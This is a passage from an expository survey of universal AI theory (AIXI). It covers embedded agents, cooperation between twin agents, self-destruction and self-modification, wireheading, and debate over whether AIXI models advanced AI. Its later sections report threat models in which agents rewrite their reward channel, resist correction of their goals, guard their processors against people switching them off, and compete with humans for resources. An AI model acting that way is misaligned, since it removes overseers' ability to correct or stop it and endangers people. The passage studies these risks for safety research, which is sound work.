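An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these private beliefs with a shared one. All agents know one another's policies and use the same probability distribution over universes to predict what would happen if an agent deviated. This distribution can describe real connections between agents, such as kinship or a rule that both players must run the same program. With a suitable distribution, every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is also an embedded equilibrium, and every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but neither converse holds.

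The convergence theorems assume that each agent plays an embedded best response and that its mixture has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. With probability close to 1, play eventually comes as close as desired to the following:

| Setting | Additional condition | What play approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with visible moves and known rewards | none | subjective embedded equilibrium |
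| The same | all agents have the same mixture | embedded equilibrium |
| The same | beliefs treat the agents' policies as independent | Nash equilibrium |
| General environments with private observations | none | subjective correlated embedded equilibrium |

"Correlated" in the last row means the agents' private histories may be related, as if each had received a private message before the rest of the game.

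The result for general environments guarantees little about how well the agents do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* deterministic policies, in any environment, form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, agents with dogmatic priors can be in equilibrium while doing nothing forever. Subjective versions of Nash equilibrium allow exactly the same behaviour in general environments. In a repeated game with known rewards, the agents at least can't be wrong about the reward for each combination of moves.

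### A class of universes that contains its own agents

These theorems apply to universal agents only if the class of universes contains the agents that reason about it. Reflective oracles provide one such class, and Meulemans and colleagues construct another from what they call a reflective universal inductor.

A reflective oracle handles queries about the output of any program, but the new oracle handles only queries about the predictions of the universal mixture M, written in bits. A program can query whether M assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being b after history h. The answer may be random only if that probability equals p. Ten such queries narrow down a probability to within about 0.001. M is a mixture over programs that can make these queries, so the oracle and M have to be consistent with each other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent pair exists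 for every suitable prior, but they don't know whether it is unique.

The two oracles differ in how they treat programs that may never stop. A reflective oracle may divide the probability that such a program gives no output between the two possible outputs in any way, while the reflective universal inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's mixture does. In an online discussion of the work by Meulemans and colleagues, Wyeth placed the inductor halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

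The new oracle has two disadvantages. It works for only one prior, so all the agents that use it must share that prior, whereas agents with different priors can use the same reflective oracle. Before it works out each bit, a program must also set a limit on how many questions it can ask. This rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so the agents have to approximate it.

They do this with the k-step planners from the previous section, which rely on their self-model after the first k steps. As the self-model learns to predict the outcome of k-step searches, each new search builds on earlier ones, so the agent in effect looks 2k steps ahead, then 3k, and so on. This can fail when k is fixed, as the earlier counterexample to Self-AIXI's convergence shows. If k grows without limit and the approximation errors shrink to zero, the agents converge to approximate subjective correlated equilibria.

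### Whether the cooperation is justified

The argument for cooperation between similar agents depends on the claims that an agent should treat its choice as evidence, that its beliefs about actions it never takes are sound, and that a simplicity prior justifies expecting similarity.

Meulemans and colleagues defend conditioning on one's own action, arguing that a physical agent's decision is a process inside the universe and not an intervention from outside. Ortega defends the opposite rule, which treats the action as an intervention and guards against self-delusion. However, the link between twin agents' choices is real, because the same program produces both.

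A causal reasoner can accept that the link is real and that its twin will probably make the same choice, yet still argue for defecting because it earns more whatever the twin does. It can also object that comparing the earnings of causal and evidential twins is unfair, because the two kinds face different opponents. The dispute matters less to a designer who chooses the program for both agents. Programs that cooperate with their copies earn 3 each instead of 1, so the designer has a good reason to prefer them.

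Beliefs about untried actions are a weaker point. Suppose two agents always cooperate. The mixtures above gave the small probability ε to both agents defecting. If ε goes instead to one agent defecting while the other cooperates, the mixtures still approach certainty of mutual cooperation, but a defector now expects 5. Cooperation is then no longer a best response, even though the two sets of beliefs agree about everything the agents will observe while they cooperate. In the repeated dilemma, the prior favours the beliefs in which the agents act similarly, and no later experience tests whether those beliefs are right.

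Random exploration, the usual remedy, could make matters worse. If each twin occasionally defects because of its own coin toss, the other will usually be cooperating at the time. The agents would learn that defecting earns a reward of almost 5, and they could stop cooperating. To avoid this, an agent would have to distinguish defections caused by a coin toss from those it chose by reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues leave safe and effective exploration for embedded agents as an open problem. They also warn that joint beliefs can make dogmatic priors worse, since an agent may treat its deviation alone as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward.

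The same difficulty limits how far the theory improves on functional decision theory, which tells an agent to ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever it runs. Nobody has a satisfactory mathematical account of this question for a deterministic procedure, because its output could not have been different. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this impossible case by making the agent uncertain about which policy it is running. This works until the agent has learned its own policy, after which the value of a deviation depends on the tiny weight remaining on other possibilities.

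Meulemans and colleagues argue that the prior favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares the copy with only one particular alternative. Suppose the agent's policy takes 100 bits, and describing the other agent as a copy takes 5 more. The copy is then far more likely than any given different agent with a 100-bit program, but there may be a huge number of such agents, and their weights add up. So α depends on how many bits it takes to say "run the same program again" compared with "read in a new program". That difference may be only a few bits, and it varies with the universal machine. The theorem on mutual information holds for every machine, but it doesn't guarantee an α above the threshold for cooperation on any of them.

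A simplicity prior also favours links between agents other than imitation. A program in which the second agent does the opposite of the first is barely longer than one in which it does the same. An agent that believed the other would do the opposite would take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will defect. A shared history of matching moves can rule this out, so the argument for cooperation is much stronger when agents have such a history, or know that they run the same software, than when they rely on the prior alone.

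### Models trained on actions and observations

Meulemans and colleagues compare their mixture M with foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems, because both predict sequences that can contain actions and observations. A foundation model predicts directly, without simulating agents that simulate each other, much as an embedded agent gets its predictions from M. They also suggest that agents built on the same model could use their similarity to coordinate with little communication.

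The comparison helps describe what such networks compute, but the theorems don't apply to them. An embedded agent updates exact beliefs over one unbroken life, whereas developers train networks gradually on many separate episodes. A network that fits recent data too closely may fail when other agents change. The true universe is also unlikely to be among the hypotheses a network can represent, and the paper leaves open how well the results hold under approximation. A network trained on human text also risks the self-delusion described earlier, unless training on its own behaviour gives it a more accurate self-model.

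*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a practical agent of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its network first learns from 200,000 games of 100 rounds between random agents whose policies are simple tables. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value of each move, then gives higher-value moves more probability than the network predicts. This is a softer version of one-step planning with a self-model. Each later phase adds 20,000 new games to the data and trains the network on all of them.

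If the random agents are independent of each other, the first set of games contains no link between the players' simultaneous moves, so cooperating can benefit a player only through its effect on later rounds. Later phases could create a link if both players in a phase use the same network and that network cooperates more than earlier ones did. In the combined data, a cooperative move would then be evidence that the game comes from that phase, and therefore that the other player will cooperate too. The strength of this link would depend on the proportions of different games in the training data, which developers can measure and change, rather than on the length of programs for a universal machine.

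## Agents that the environment can alter or destroy

In the models described so far, nothing in the world can damage the agent. A trap can take away all its future reward, but the agent goes on choosing actions by the same rule. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is computing the player. A robot running an approximation of AIXI could be damaged, because its choices would come from a processor that other objects can hit.

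### The anvil problem

Such a robot might drop an anvil on its own processor because it does not expect this to end its choices. Critics of AIXI raised this "anvil problem" in online discussions. Nate Soares analysed the underlying difficulty in a 2015 report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant took it up in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Step by step, the argument is:

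1. Every environment in AIXI's class takes the agent's actions as inputs. None of them computes those actions.
2. When AIXI plans, it assumes that after every possible percept it will take the best available action.
3. A real agent's actions come from a processor, and an anvil can crush it.
4. From then on the agent chooses nothing, whatever its plan assumed.
5. The agent has never lived through the loss of its processor, so its percepts have never contradicted the plan.

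If dropping the anvil seems to promise even a small reward, the agent may therefore do it.

AIXI can represent the danger, because its class includes environments in which a falling anvil leads to zero reward forever, whatever actions follow. The argument concerns how much weight these environments get. A program that simulates the robot and its surroundings by the laws of physics can serve as an environment for AIXI only if it also specifies where the actions enter the simulation, for example at the wires to the motors. If the anvil crushes the processor but misses the wires, this program predicts that the actions will still control the motors. A program that ignores the actions once the processor breaks needs extra code. If that code takes 20 bits, the prior favours continued control by about a million to one.

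One reply is that the agent can learn from lesser damage. If a falling tool breaks its arm, it sees that its commands no longer move the arm, and programs that predicted this gain weight. If someone switches the processor off for an hour, the agent finds afterwards that the clock has jumped and that its motors did nothing in between. That counts against the program in which the motors always carry out the agent's commands. But the agent survived each of these events, and another percept followed every time someone switched it off, so its history also supports the prediction that another percept always will. Damage that changes how the processor chooses actions is harder to learn from, because the agent has to interpret the evidence with the damaged processor.

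Another reply, from a commenter in the debate over *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a forum post about AIXItl, was that every agent without detailed knowledge of its environment has this problem. On this view, the more successful program in the post's example wins because its designer knew the rules of the game, and an ignorant agent can survive only if it is unlikely to ruin itself by accident before it has learned enough. The commenter is right about ruin in general, since no agent can learn safely about a trap by falling into it. Designers could also raise the prior weight of environments in which a crushed processor means no more reward. AIXI would then avoid anvils, but the designers would have to foresee every other kind of damage.

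### Missing probability as death

AIXI's definition already contains something that resembles death, because the semimeasures in its class may leave some of the probability for the next percept unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall

L_ν(h a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h a)

as the probability that the agent dies after taking action a. A policy chooses actions from histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that, under the recursive definition of value, this kind of death is worth exactly as much as an endless state with zero reward.

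A reward of 0 is the worst possible if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the best possible if they lie between −1 and 0. Suppose an agent knows its environment and has a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It can work carefully for a reward of 0.5 per step, work fast for a reward of 0.8 per step with a 10 per cent risk of death at each step, or jump off a cliff.

| Behaviour | Value with the original rewards | Value if every reward is 1 lower |
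|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Work fast | 0.38 | −0.09 |
| Jump | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but it can reverse them if the agent might die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and some other action has positive value. They also prove that it seeks certain death whenever it can if rewards are negative.

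They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, so it would not keep improving itself until it was dangerous. They acknowledge that giving an agent a safe way to destroy itself is a serious design problem. The agent would also be hard to use, because it would have a reason to stop working as soon as it found a way to do so.

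An agent that does not know its environment assigns a lower probability to death the longer it survives. The fast worker might be in the risky environment or in a safe version of it, which gives the same relative odds to the percepts but never ends. Each step the worker survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. If the odds start even, they are about 8 to 1 in favour of the safe environment after 20 steps and 194 to 1 after 50. Martin and colleagues prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along its actual history, even when the true risk does not.

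They call this counterintuitive, but the update is sound. An outside observer with the same prior who watched the agent survive 50 steps would draw the same conclusion. But in a risky world, only the lucky agents survive to draw it. An agent that never goes near the cliff keeps its initial belief about the danger of jumping, because its percepts are equally likely in both environments.

This gives AIXI a kind of death but does not solve the anvil problem. The missing probability comes from programs that keep running without producing more output, and their output need not stop exactly when the agent's processor would break.

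### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's chance of dying. They propose that it may instead represent ignorance, since the world may go on after a hypothesis stops making predictions.

On this reading, ν and a policy π no longer determine a single probability distribution over histories. They determine a set of distributions, called a credal set, which fill in the missing probability in every possible way. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that do not add up. Here it equals the expected utility under the worst distribution in the set:

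value of π = min_p E_p[u],

where u is the utility of the whole history and p ranges over the credal set. The agent then picks the policy with the best worst case.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. Otherwise the two readings of missing probability can lead to different choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the agent counts each missing reward as 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 4/3.

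Treating missing probability as ignorance also removes the odd effect of lowering all rewards. In the cliff example, the agent would count missing probability as a reward of −1 forever. The three behaviours would then be worth −0.50, −0.62 and −1, in the same order as before the rewards were lowered.

Wyeth and Hutter show that a program can approximate these pessimistic values from below if the utilities are continuous and non-negative and a program can approximate both the utilities and the probabilities from below. A program cannot always approximate the values under the death reading this way, for example when some rewards are negative. They point out that their result does not improve on the known result that a program can approach a nearly optimal version of AIXI. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An agent could instead normalise the probabilities, which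 would make action 2 in the perilous environment worth 2. The mathematics is compatible with all these readings, so a designer who uses semimeasures has to choose one.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own program may change its later choices. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal because an edit can leave them unable to pursue their goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still pursue it.

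Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when this argument holds. In their model, each action has a part that affects the world and a part that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score.

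Suppose the agent would average 0.6 by its original standard if it kept playing properly, and 0.1 after the change, because its later versions would have no reason to play well. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates value:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the later one | the present one | 0.6 | 1 |
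| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | the present one | the modified one | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will go on playing well, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original standard, at least on the histories it reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, while the later theorem allows the agent to break ties in any way.

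An agent with AIXI's dualistic view of the world is typically ignorant in this sense, and the anvil problem is an example of such accidental self-damage. The theorem on realistic agents does not solve the problem, because it assumes that the agent already knows which actions modify it and how.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the agent to learn better goals over time, it may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also delete any rule that makes it explore, if exploring lowers the reward it expects. Everitt and colleagues list all of these as open issues.

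It is also hard for an agent to know that its later versions will act well. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on agents that use formal proof to reason about their successors. Some naive designs for such agents put off an important task forever, because each version trusts the next to do it. Others cannot justify even an obviously safe change to their own code. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem because their realistic agents can calculate the expected result of any modification.

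### The agent as part of the world's computation

In these models, a separate machine still runs the agent's program. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove that separation in two stages. They begin with the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence and Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given computer can run.

In the first stage, the agent's code and memory sit inside the environment, which can read and rewrite them, but an outside machine still runs the code. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code. The environment's responses can also depend on the agent's code. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

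Orseau and Ring (2012) show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that when the environment can rewrite the agent's memory, in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. The game from the first section, which rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did two steps earlier, makes this plausible. If the environment keeps wiping the agent's memory, a deterministic agent always makes the same move and earns nothing, so it does better to randomise.

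In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent. The agent is now a set of bits b_1 that its programmers place in the world at the start, and b_t is what the world's computation has made of those bits by step t. Let ρ be the programmers' best estimate of the rule by which the world develops. The value of a sequence of bit patterns is

V(b_1 … b_t) = Σ ρ(b_{t+1} | b_1 … b_t) · [γ_{t+1} · u(b_1 … b_{t+1}) + V(b_1 … b_{t+1})],

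where the sum runs over all possible next patterns b_{t+1}, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γ_{t+1} is its discount weight. The best agent is the initial pattern b_1 with the highest V(b_1) among those of at most l bits. AIXI's formula takes a maximum over actions at every step, but this one takes a single maximum, over initial programs. After that, everything the agent does follows from ρ.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, and the utility is 1 while it is intact and 0 otherwise. Suppose one program keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 at each step, and another learns to dodge gliders and raises that probability to 0.99. With γ = 0.9 and weights that add up to 1, the first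 program has a value of 0.47 and the second 0.91. An agent that ignores threats to itself scores badly, so the formula selects against it without any theory of self-knowledge.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the framework is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. AIXI's definition supports theorems about what the agent learns and which policies it can match. The formula for embedded agents ranks every possible program but gives no description of the best one, including whether it learns, plans or has a model of itself. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they lack insight into ρ, the rule of the actual universe. Their formula is best understood as an exact statement of the designer's problem, and a theory would also need some account of the solution.

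### Agents as automata inside a universal computer

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) adds more structure to the environment. Its environment is a computation that can simulate any algorithm and in which each part changes only in response to its neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

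An agent in such a world is an automaton with input cells, output cells and a finite number of internal cells. One function of the inputs and the internal state determines the output, and another determines the next internal state. Suppose the input cells include everything outside the automaton that can affect its internal cells over some fixed number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton then behaves exactly like a policy that has an internal state and interacts with a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many hidden states.

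This recovers the usual separation between agent and environment from a world that contains both, but the agent can still be destroyed. A glider that crosses the boundary counts as an input, and the wreckage it leaves behind counts as another internal state. An automaton also has only finitely many internal states, so it can never produce some sequences of inputs and outputs.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose an objective for agents that are always smaller than their world. They call it interactivity:

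interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour),

where K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Behaviour here includes both inputs and outputs. Suppose the future behaviour is 1,000 bits long. If the bits are all zeros, both terms are small and interactivity is close to 0. If they are random and unrelated to the past, both terms are about 1,000 and interactivity is again close to 0. It is high only if the behaviour is complex but the past makes it predictable.

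However, the exact definition does not quite capture continual learning. An automaton that repeats the same stored string of 1,000 random bits has an interactivity of nearly 1,000, although it learns nothing. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by using two predictors of the agent's future behaviour, one frozen and one that goes on learning. They measure interactivity as the frozen predictor's squared error minus the learning predictor's. If the agent repeats itself, a predictor that has learned the pattern gains nothing from further learning, so the score falls to zero. An agent trained to maximise this score therefore does badly if it stops learning.

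In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had to produce behaviour that its linear predictor could keep learning. A deep network with only linear layers maintained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. A network with ReLU units, which are common non-linear units, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Making the linear network deeper increased its interactivity a lot, and making it wider helped slightly. The results show that standard networks can fail to keep learning indefinitely even when the agent controls everything it sees. The experiments had no outside world, so they did not test whether such agents would do well at a task or learn to avoid damage.

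### Taking control of the reward

An agent inside the world can also tamper with the signals it receives. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a program between the agent and the environment that the agent can rewrite as it likes. An agent that maximises reward sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. It does this once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is its average reward without the box. For r̄ = 0.6, the threshold is about 71 per cent. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), interviewer Luke Muehlhauser compares this to rats that "wirehead" when scientists let them stimulate their own reward circuits.

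Other goals do not necessarily help. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations uses the box to feed itself those observations, and an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs uses it to make them predictable. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which mostly leaves the box alone because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this kind of agent may suit general AI best. It behaves as its designers intended, but nothing in its goal limits what it may do to people to learn more.

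Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code too. An agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its code survives, so maximising reward becomes the same as surviving. They argue for this only informally and in a special case, where the environment can replace the agent with a simple program that never uses the box to its advantage. The case still shows how the risk changes as agents improve. An agent that does not understand that an anvil can crush its processor may destroy itself, while one that understands this has a reason to guard its processor, even against people who want to switch it off.

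*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, makes progressively more of the agent part of its environment, and lists the new ways the agent can seize reward at each stage. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* says that AIXI's eventual "degeneration into reward hijacking" prevents anyone from using it for arbitrary tasks. It proposes BoMAI, an agent that tries to maximize only the current episode's reward and, until the episode ends, can interact only with an operator in a sealed room.

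Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne make the most detailed case for this danger in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every past reward fits two hypotheses. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number that the camera sees. The argument rests on six premises:

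1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, so it considers both.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. Its prior does not strongly favour the box over the camera.
4. Finding out which hypothesis is right costs little. The agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
5. An agent with many possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including lasting control of its reward.
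6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people who try to stop it.

The second and fourth premises can imply that the agent will run the test even if it finds the camera hypothesis unlikely. Suppose the work that people want earns a reward of 0.7 a step, the test takes up one step of work, and the camera hypothesis is 1 per cent likely. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step by leaving the card in place. By the same calculation as for actions A and B in the section on planning, the test is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than 231 steps. If the card works, the agent's remaining aim is to keep anyone from removing it. Since more resources always make this slightly more certain, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that such an agent would compete with people for them, probably with catastrophic results.

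The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because a system that has learned a lot about people may strongly favour the intended hypothesis from the start. The second premise assumes that the agent plans far ahead to maximise its reward, and not every system trained with rewards has to do this. Designers can also try to change the agent. For instance, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is unlikely to seize control of its reward if its mentor never does.

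### Whether AIXI is the right model of advanced AI

AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation launched in 2026, bases its programme on the belief that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons become more like AIXI as they become more powerful. It wants to study risks and safeguards in variants of AIXI and then test the conclusions on agents built from language models.

A commenter on the launch announcement finds it plausible that one could *define* a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but much less clear that the systems developers actually train will do so. The commenter argues that, in practice, people use reward to tell a system what they want. In the problem AIXI solves, reward is simply the quantity to maximise and need not mean anything. Nothing in that problem requires the agent to respond to what people were trying to convey, so it is unsurprising that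 such an agent seizes its reward.

The commenter prefers to model advanced AI as an "assistance game", in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to infer. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that approximate solutions to these games can fail in a similar way, because the machine gets information about the person's goals only through its own hardware. The commenter replies that people also know their senses are physical devices and still learn what others want. The commenter adds that developers now combine training on human text with short episodes of reinforcement learning and fairly secure rewards. This approach persists because it conveys what people want reasonably well, so developers will move to longer horizons only if that remains true.

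Both sides of the exchange think that no choice of rewards will reliably convey to an AIXI-like agent what people want. This is the conclusion of the 2022 argument and also the commenter's complaint about such agents. The two sides disagree about whether developers will build these agents.

AIXI Labs answers part of the objection by describing the central problem as how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without the agent corrupting the teaching. This description already treats reward as a signal. Wyeth, who works there, takes the "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain this problem. Textbook models leave the problem out because they assume that no mistake is permanent. AIXI Labs concedes that its claim about convergence needs a more rigorous basis, and that it does not know how closely real agents will come to resemble AIXI.

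This is a good defence of AIXI as a test case for safety methods, since a method that fails against a planner with unlimited computation may also fail against a very capable one. It is a weaker defence of AIXI as a forecast. Better evidence would be a result the commenter describes, in which a series of agents, each better than the last at an assistance game, begins with something like present training methods and ends with an agent that ignores what people are trying to tell it.
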